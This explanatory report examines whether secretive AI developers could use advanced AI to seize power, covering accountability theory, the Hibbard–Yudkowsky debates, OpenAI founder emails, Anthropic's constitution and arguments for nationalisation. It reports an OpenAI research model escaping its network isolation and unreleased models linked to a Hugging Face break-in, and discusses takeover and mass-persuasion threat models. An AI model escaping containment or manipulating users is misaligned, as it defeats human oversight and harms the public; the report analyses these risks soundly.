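# Unaccountable AI developers, world domination, and the case for government-led AI development

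## What accountability means for an AI project, and who builds advanced AI today

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they do much of the work out of public view. Some writers fear that such a company, or a small group inside it, could use advanced AI to take control of the world for its own benefit. Several of them want a national government to lead the work, as do others who care mainly about national security or public ownership. Critics answer that governments lack the ability, or that a government project would concentrate more dangerous power than any company holds.

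### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, require performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how a US government project might limit its own risks, requires it in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote in late November that even the companies' internal models had not reached superintelligence.

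A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. It trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can use the system without paying to train it, though they still need computers to run it. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. Accountability to outsiders therefore cannot sensibly require AI projects to publish everything.

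### Seeing, questioning and stopping

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as a compliment close in meaning to "responsible" or "fair", and an observer can check whether it applies. An AI project is accountable in this sense if outsiders can see what it does, demand reasons for it, and stop it or punish the people who run it.

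Outsiders can have one of these powers without the others. Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because releasing information to the public gives no particular body the job of examining it. He also agrees with scholars who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition, since without it an actor is merely volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot impose a penalty, as is often the case, may still win redress, and bad publicity can end an official's career.

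Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, although the prospect of it can restrain people beforehand. For most organisations the delay is tolerable, but an AI project might by then have become too powerful for its forum to sanction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. A project could in principle hold such a lead and leave everybody alone, but only by choice. Even if it published its research and answered every question, nobody could make it stop. The political scientist Olsen, in a passage quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes in accountability "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". On that view, a forum has to become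 more powerful as the actor does.

### Why "private" does not mean "unaccountable"

"Private company" can mean a company that the state does not own or one whose shares the public cannot buy. Being private in either sense does not determine who can see what the company is doing, question it or stop it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Its filing for the sale reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Investors can study such figures, press managers about them and sell their shares, and regulators can punish false statements. These checks concern the company as an investment, and revenue figures don't show what an unreleased model can do or whose instructions it follows.

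According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei marked the listing by promising, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He meant that the company would take as long as safety required. But shareholders and public officials are the people best placed to impose consequences on Anthropic, so someone who distrusts the company could take the promise as a warning.

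A laboratory without listed shares may still be accountable to courts, and to outside examiners if it gives them access. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. From 12 August to 29 October, while Anthropic was still unlisted, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined research at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. This gave METR a far closer view of the company's models than a shareholder could get from a revenue table.

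The public saw less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had used its right to redact to remove a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.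 METR could publish that opinion but could not order Anthropic to act on it. Bovens allows that an actor may take on an obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit, though an actor who invites an auditor can also decline to invite it again.

A classified state programme has nearly the opposite profile. The public may not know that it exists, but ministers, cleared legislators and government auditors can inspect it, question its managers and cut off its funding. In the United States, congressional committees do this for secret intelligence work. Such a programme can be both secret and accountable if these overseers learn enough and are willing to act. Hastings-Woodhouse does not assume this, and recommends that a government AGI project have whistleblower protections, an anonymous channel for dissent by technical staff, a board of technical experts with binding authority under an act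 of Congress, and specialised auditors in addition to the usual government oversight. Both states and companies can run unaccountable projects, meaning projects whose conduct outsiders cannot see, question or correct by sanction.

### People seizing power and AI escaping control

Sotala and Yampolskiy separate two dangers that writing about AGI often treats together. The first is that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it, and they mention its possible use in planning military operations and political takeovers. The second is that AGI might act in harmful ways that its makers never intended, even if they meant well. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey deals mainly with this loss of control, whereas the dispute over unaccountable developers is mainly about people who keep control of their AI and use it to seize power.

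The year's best-known accidents are evidence about loss of control, but they don't show that anyone at a developer wants to rule. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got past the barriers isolating it from outside networks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

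Reducing one danger of AI can increase another. An AI system that obeys its operators perfectly would end the fear of runaway machines, but it would also be the ideal tool for an operator planning a coup. In a current example that Mills reports, people inside Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community are debating whether to keep the strongest models for use within the companies instead of releasing them. That might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would leave those abilities with a few thousand employees at most, and outsiders could hardly see how anyone used them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

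### Regulating, owning and directing

A government that regulates AI sets rules and penalties but leaves developers to decide what they build. A 2023 US executive order, reversed in January 2025, took this approach. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that it required companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to notify the government and disclose the results of certain safety tests. The order did not require companies to run any particular test.

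Owning shares in a company gives the holder a claim on its profits, but not necessarily control over its work. A public pension fund can hold stock in a developer for decades without choosing any of its research projects. A state may be able to direct development, deciding what developers build, when, and under what security, without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, an American law under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. Read literally, the act might let one government project monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

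In this report, government-led development means that the state directs the project, with or without owning it. A regulator stands outside the project and can hold it to account, but once the state directs the project, some other body has to hold the state to account.

### The frontier in late 2026

The four American frontier developers most often in the news are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Meta and several Chinese firms also train large models. Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly traded company, Anthropic has just become one, and SpaceX went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). No government directs any of the four. ETV Bharat notes that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

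More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and some may want to shape the debates they describe, but other evidence supports their claim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reports the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, where a lower score is better. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing a very large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal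 model. The scores are self-reported, and Mowshowitz notes OpenAI's admission that it tested on a small body of text. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

AI now does part of the research that produces these models. In an outside estimate, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, called that share very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive with AI as without it, but METR treated those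 answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. The index also has weaknesses, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. People still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

The estimate depends on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. An outsider may therefore notice an acceleration only after it is well under way, which would make it much harder for any forum to act in time.

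The developers' own statements support the same conclusion, though they have had less outside checking. On 12 September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. However, it credits its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR gave AI a much larger share of the credit at Anthropic. The two accounts concern different companies and measures, so they may both be right. Pachocki expects that AI-driven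 research could bring a burst of fundamental advances as early as 2027, and he wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better.

There are three competing positions on what to do about developers in this situation. The first is that an AI project answerable to nobody outside it would use advanced AI to take control of the world, so no such project should be allowed to reach that point. The second is that a national government should lead the development of the most capable systems, for security, public control or both. The third is that several private developers should be kept in competition under public oversight, because a single project would be a greater threat, whoever runs it.

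## The argument that an unaccountable AI project would seek to control the world

People who fear an unaccountable AI developer usually reason from three premises:

1. The first project to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain enough power to dominate everyone else.
2. The people who control an AI project build the AI to serve their own ends.
3. Secrecy removes the outside checks that would otherwise restrain them.

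The argument's conclusion is that an unaccountable AI project would seek to control the world for its own benefit. Whether a company could overpower a state depends on technology and armed force. Even if it could, the argument still relies on a claim about motives and a claim about secrecy.

### "Would" and "might"

The word "would" makes the conclusion very strong, because it means that every project with enough power and secrecy would try to take over. A single project whose leaders had the chance and declined it would refute the claim. The leaders of every such project must also be selfish in a particular way, since a person can build AI to get rich and be satisfied with being rich. The argument therefore assumes, without stating it, that ruling the world would serve the leaders' ends better than anything else they could do with the AI. It also assumes that secrecy would remove every check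 at once, including investors, rival companies and the consciences of the staff.

A weaker conclusion is that such a project might seek control, with a high enough probability to matter. This requires that some of the people likely to end up in charge have goals that domination would serve, and that secrecy makes them harder to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders of the winning project had a 5 per cent chance of abusing a decisive lead. The strong conclusion would be false, but nobody would license a power station with the same chance of ruining the country around it. The race may also favour people who badly want power, since they have more reason to try to be first.

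### Hibbard against the Singularity Institute

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is an early defence of the premise about motives. It criticises the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that hoped to build "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence with humane values. The "singularity" is the moment when machine intelligence surpasses the human level and transforms society. The Institute had argued that Congress would produce unworkable rules, and that rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the problem.

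Hibbard called this a fundamental error. He wrote that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and that the researchers' intentions would not determine the outcome anyway. He expected the key ideas to come from individuals, many of them public-spirited, but thought wealthy organisations would then read those ideas in the open literature, buy them, or hire the people who had them. Governments might simply seize them, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AI to run on five-billion-dollar computers whose owners would choose its values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought the dangerous systems would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

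Hibbard also saw two loopholes in the Institute's guidelines. They used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so an organisation could define the words to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines. They also left the AI's early values to its programmers. Finally, the Institute modelled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence, which Hibbard thought insufficient without sensory experience and learning from reward.

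Hibbard's remedy was a strong public movement that would push government into regulating AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution. He did not call for the state to build AI itself in the critique, and he listed governments among the self-serving builders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Institute, answered within a day. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he agreed that good intentions were a poor safeguard and added that the intentions and competence of governments were no better. But he thought Hibbard had the wrong danger in mind, because few people want to destroy the world on purpose and the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that making an AI hold any chosen set of values is extremely hard. Anyone who understood how to do it could equally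 build an AI that represented the whole species, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as private advantage. Without that understanding, a developer would lose control of the AI and die with everyone else, so people who fought over the AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

Yudkowsky's reply hardly disputes Hibbard's account of what organisations want. He claims that people with selfish aims would fail to build an AI that served them, because anyone with the necessary skill would also be decent. He gave little evidence for that link, and a later forum post, *My true rejection*, questioned it on the grounds that working out what all of humanity wants is difficult, so an AI with a much simpler goal ought to be easier to build. Hibbard answered on 11 May that AIs built to maximise profit might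 end up "empowering their owners at everyone else's expense", and that AIs built for military victory might kill many people.

They also disagreed about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky rejected six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard, including that AI is a tool that amplifies its users' goals, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, and that officials can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard denied holding several of them, but he defended inspection, arguing that officials already judge whether nuclear plants are safe. In a post of 26 May he added that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, and that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety "for mildly selfish motives".

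Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard posted a draft on 29 May that went well beyond the critique. It would require any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) to start with human happiness as its only goal, recognised from faces, voices and body language. Under the strict version, only a government project would be allowed to build such machines, just as only the government could build atomic bombs under the wartime Manhattan Project. A looser version would also license private projects, with inspectors inside their design teams. So Hibbard did come to favour state development, provided that an aggressive public movement controlled the government.

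The next day, Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky as saying that an AI with this goal could satisfy it by filling the world with tiny happy mannequins, and that the proposal itself showed how democracies make fatal mistakes. Hibbard thought that any truly intelligent machine would know the difference between a contented person and a doll. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

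More than twenty years later, the evidence favours Hibbard on whether people can direct AI at narrow ends. Companies sell AI systems that follow instructions well enough to earn billions of dollars, and nobody had to complete a theory of morality first. People may not be able to direct systems far more capable than themselves, however, and an OpenAI research model's escape from isolation in 2026 suggests that control is already imperfect. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, anyone who tried to rule the world with it would cause a disaster instead of becoming a dictator, and outsiders would have just as much reason to want to stop the attempt.

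Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave the Institute's fuller answer to whose values should count. It proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes that converged. Yudkowsky described the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and argued that nobody else would advise a programmer to listen to Dennis. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers' choice of starting point would have a huge effect on everyone. But he worried less about villains than about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, who he thought were far more likely to build a powerful AI first.

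In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard replied that if people ignored politics, as the Institute advised, the only remaining path to friendly AI was for the Institute to build it before anyone else. In a May 2006 message about a conference on the singularity, he wrote that the Institute appeared to intend its AI to "take over the world before governments have time to react", though he thought this very unlikely to happen. Yudkowsky would have said that humanity, not the Institute, would then be in charge, but humanity would have had no chance to refuse the arrangement.

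### Four motives for seeking control

The phrase "their own ends" covers several motives, and they support the argument to different degrees.

Profit alone is a weak reason to rule the world, since a company can make a lot of money without doing so. It is a better reason to conceal dangers and influence people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a warning by Anthropic's Amodei that the money and power at stake will tempt AI leaders to play down risks and hide alarming test results. Profit can also serve other ends. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

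The clearest evidence about personal power comes from OpenAI's early years. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive, were its first co-chairs. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI because nobody should let one company or person control AI. OpenAI's published timeline records that the founders realised the following year that they would need billions of dollars for computing. They began to negotiate over a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

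On 20 September 2017 two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They called the negotiation the highest-stakes conversation they had ever taken part in and warned that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They wrote that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (Futurism, *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they had also been unable to fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked him whether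 AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals.

People who have no wish to rule may still try to build powerful AI first because they fear a worse rival will. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. In February 2016 Musk said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), fears the Chinese Communist Party most. Because each generation of AI can help to build the next, he thinks the leader might get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up, and he wants to make sure that no authoritarian country gets there first. A decent person can accept this reasoning, but each new project, even a defensive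 one, gives the others more to fear.

Belief in one's own benevolence may be harder still to guard against, because the person who has it sees no wrongdoing to resist. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also wanted to keep the researchers' pay separate from what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Altman had promised a month earlier to support regulation, but the plan, at least as he outlined it, gave the rest of the world no say in choosing or removing the five.

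Fear or benevolence might lead a project to seek control, but neither motive is selfish in the ordinary sense, so neither supports the conclusion that the project would seek control "for its own benefit". The second premise would be more defensible as the claim that the people in charge build AI to serve ends they have chosen themselves. That is true of nearly every project, and it allows for leaders who sincerely want to help.

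### What the developers' statements prove

The emails became public because the founders fell out and Musk sued. Much of the correspondence appeared in court filings and OpenAI's own 2024 posts. The Verge (2026) reports that pre-trial disclosure also produced entries from Brockman's diary, and that more exhibits, including Altman's 2015 plan, were released after the jury trial began. The founders' private suspicions were thus documented publicly only about seven years after the negotiation. If the founders had stayed on good terms, outsiders might never have learned that two of them feared a dictatorship.

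Sutskever and Brockman were writing privately to people they still hoped to work with, so they had little reason to posture for the public. This makes the email good evidence that insiders thought one person might gain sole control of AGI through ordinary corporate arrangements. It is much weaker evidence about what Musk would have done with that control, because Sutskever and Brockman stood to lose influence if he won the negotiation. OpenAI also had its own reasons for later publishing material that embarrassed him.

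In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he worries about by severity and puts his own industry, AI companies, fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy would require would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. But he thinks they could use their products to "brainwash" their users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for governing AI companies.

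He suggests that companies might publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, or use their products as propaganda for themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he has also said in an interview that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which happened "almost by accident".

An admission against one's own interest usually deserves some trust, but this one does little harm to Amodei's interests. A chief executive who warns about AI companies may win the confidence of customers and officials, and Amodei names several actors as more dangerous than AI companies. His warning shows that he understands the problem, but not how he or a successor would behave with a decisive lead.

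Anthropic's constitution goes further, because the company wants its models to act on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks it to. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. A company that had decided on a coup would have little reason to train its main tool to refuse to help, so the passage counts against the strong conclusion.

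Claude's constitution offers less protection if Anthropic changes its mind, since the company writes the text and can revise it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make revision difficult, but complains that the company does not address who is in charge of the process. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, has called for outside supervision. The document also contains some tension. Askell and Carlsmith, its two main authors, list as its first aim that Claude should not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI", but Anthropic runs many of those mechanisms. If its leaders gave an illegitimate order, Claude would have to recognise that their oversight was no longer appropriate.

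The constitution also supports the broader form of Hibbard's premise. As he predicted, a private organisation has chosen the values of one of the world's most capable AI systems. Those values are much more public-spirited than the pursuit of profit alone that he expected.

### Intent and customers

The ability to seize power does not show an intention to seize it, and nothing in the emails or essays shows that any developer is planning to take over. This objection is weaker against the claim that a developer might try to, because intentions can change after a technical breakthrough or a change of chief executive, and outsiders are poor judges of them. Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Musk and Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell what either man wanted. The public has only speeches and press releases to judge by. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2003 that the same difficulty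 applies equally to presidents and generals, so it is a reason to want checks on whoever holds the power, including the state.

The commercial objection is that a company that threatened its customers would lose them. Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from buyers who could go elsewhere. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, wrote that people had once been terrified that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. As long as a developer needs outside money to pay for computing, an open bid for power would ruin it.

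This restraint works only if customers can see what they object to and can leave. They can judge the product they buy, but they cannot see what the company does with a stronger model it keeps for itself. They may also not notice the product influencing them. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard observed that many free internet services earn their money from clients who want to persuade users to buy something or support a candidate. An AI could work such persuasion into ordinary conversation, and he feared this outcome most because it would grow so naturally out of existing business. Customers would also lose their leverage over a company whose AI could earn, build or take what it needed without them. It is therefore doubtful that they could restrain a company that had won the AI race, though they do restrain companies still competing.

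### Whether openness would help

One respectable reason for developers to keep their work secret is that publishing it may help reckless people. Alexander wrote his essay just after OpenAI's founders had promised to spread AI as widely as possible. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who would test a powerful AI until he was confident it was safe, and Dr Amoral, who would switch it on at once. If Dr Good publishes his designs, Dr Amoral can download them and win by skipping the tests, so the least careful developer determines how soon a powerful AI is switched on.

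The argument depends on two conditions that Alexander thought plausible. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it. The other is that powerful AI is difficult to control. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would prevent a sole owner from gathering too much power.

Even so, he feared rule by a company less than human extinction. He expected a government to act against any firm that became about a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could escape this only if its AI overtook the US military before anyone could respond, and in that case he thought it would be even madder to give everyone the designs. His response to the idea of Google secretly taking over the world was "Fine". He preferred constitutional government on the whole, but did not think losing it was comparable to extinction. This comparison leaves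 open how likely a secretive company is to take over.

Hibbard replied by asking how anyone would know that Dr Good was good. He also thought a hard takeoff unlikely, because even the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and because gaining knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. He expected the early leaders to use intelligence to make money and spend it on more intelligence, so that a few large AIs would shape everybody's life. He was less confident than Alexander that governments would regulate them well, because AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators, who would then serve the industry. He cited Volkswagen, which was able to misrepresent what its emissions software did because trade secrecy protected the code.

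Alexander and Hibbard were partly arguing about different kinds of openness. Alexander objected to publishing designs that a reckless person could run. Hibbard did want open code, but his best reasons concern what an AI is for, whom it serves and who pays for it. A developer could let inspectors examine its models' instructions and its largest uses of computing power while keeping the model weights secret. Dr Amoral would gain little from that, and others would no longer have to take Dr Good on trust. The inspectors could still be captured, which is why Hibbard wanted the public to be able to look as well.

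Hibbard also expected governments to detect secret projects from how many computers they used and how they interacted with the outside world. He has been right so far that governments can learn which projects exist, since the frontier developers are well known. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner is serving customers or preparing to deceive them.

Alexander's essay had an effect inside OpenAI. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent sent Musk a link to it. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, he added, at least for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". In March, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired*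 that admitted some of this, saying that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology.

The founders may have been sincere about safety, but a developer with worse motives would keep the same secrets and give the same explanation. Secrecy therefore weakens outside checks even when the developer is honest, because outsiders cannot tell honest developers from dishonest ones. However, the strong conclusion requires secrecy to remove every check, and it does not.

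### Whether staff would refuse or leak

Employees can see work that is hidden from outsiders, and Hibbard relied on them to reveal it. He wrote in 2003 that nobody could hide an intelligent machine for long in a rich, open society with many whistle-blowers. He added that an ambitious project needs many people, and that such people take bribes, quarrel and inform on one another. Recent events partly support him, because the public learned how strong Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were from insiders who spoke to Axios.

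However, a leak only helps if somebody acts on it, and those disclosures came after the models had been built. Staff may also share their leaders' motives. Many talented people would join a project to keep AI out of worse hands, though hardly anyone would join one to make its chief executive a dictator. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Musk told the team that "we have right on our side". If such a project changed course, the employees who objected most strongly might resign, leaving staff who were more willing to go along.

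A would-be ruler also needs the staff's cooperation only while people do the work. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A handful of people could likewise control a developer if AI took over most of its research and security. The models would then have to refuse harmful orders in the employees' place, and the few people still in charge of training could try to train them not to refuse.

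## The case for putting a national government in charge

If customers, employees and the AI models themselves might all fail to stop a developer, the state is the obvious place to turn. It has courts, police and an army, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who run it. Writers who want a national government to lead the development of the most capable systems argue that only an elected government has the right to make decisions this large, that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, that rival companies cannot slow down for safety, and that developers have already lost control of some of what they build. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. These writers also want different things from the state, since some hope it would build superintelligence before China does and others hope it would abandon the attempt.

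### Elected authority

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the argument from legitimacy most bluntly. His column of 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), called AI a weapon of mass destruction and objected to leaving it "in the hands of oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depended on it. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), a follow-up three days later, described nationalisation as "a sovereignty question". He argues that the public should take the industry away from its owners because they will decide matters that affect everybody and nobody elected them.

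Much of Ackerman's evidence concerns how developers treat risk. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a rule about when officials may block a product in advance does not legalise smaller harms. Still, it is odd for a company to propose the number of casualties at which the public may step in, and this supports his complaint about who decides. He also notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and continues to develop it.

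Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted part of this case. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 2 March that he had told users of X that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Altman said he had thought so for a long time, though he did not expect it to happen on the current trajectory. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters, and said the thought of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the state frightened him.

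The remark suited Altman's interests that weekend. Anthropic had just turned down a Pentagon contract because it lacked explicit bans on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own contract hours later, and Altman was defending that decision to angry users and employees. He also told them that he would be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. That possibility is the main difficulty for the argument from legitimacy, because winning an election does not make everything a government does with a powerful AI legitimate. OpenAI's contract relied partly on the Pentagon's existing policies, and Kahn quotes Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who pointed out that the department can change them whenever it wants.

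The argument must also explain why the state should direct AI development rather than just regulate it. Elected governments decide how safe aircraft must be without designing them. In an earlier post, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman answers that only the state has power comparable to that of the technology billionaires, and that they are trying to make the state depend on AI. If he is right about the dependence, the state has a reason to act soon, but it is also less certain that officials could run the companies without deferring to their former leaders.

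Ackerman wants the state to pay the owners nothing, though his subtitle suggests "$20 and bus fare". He named the Defense Production Act as the legal tool for the takeover. But the Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. A legal commentary in Reason (2026) argues that even Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would violate the clause. Taking all of it for nothing would be even harder to defend. A lawful purchase would be very expensive, since Anthropic alone reached a value of about $2 trillion on its stock-market debut. Ackerman's argument for public control is stronger than his argument for confiscation, because appealing to lawful authority is hard to reconcile with ignoring the legal limits on it.

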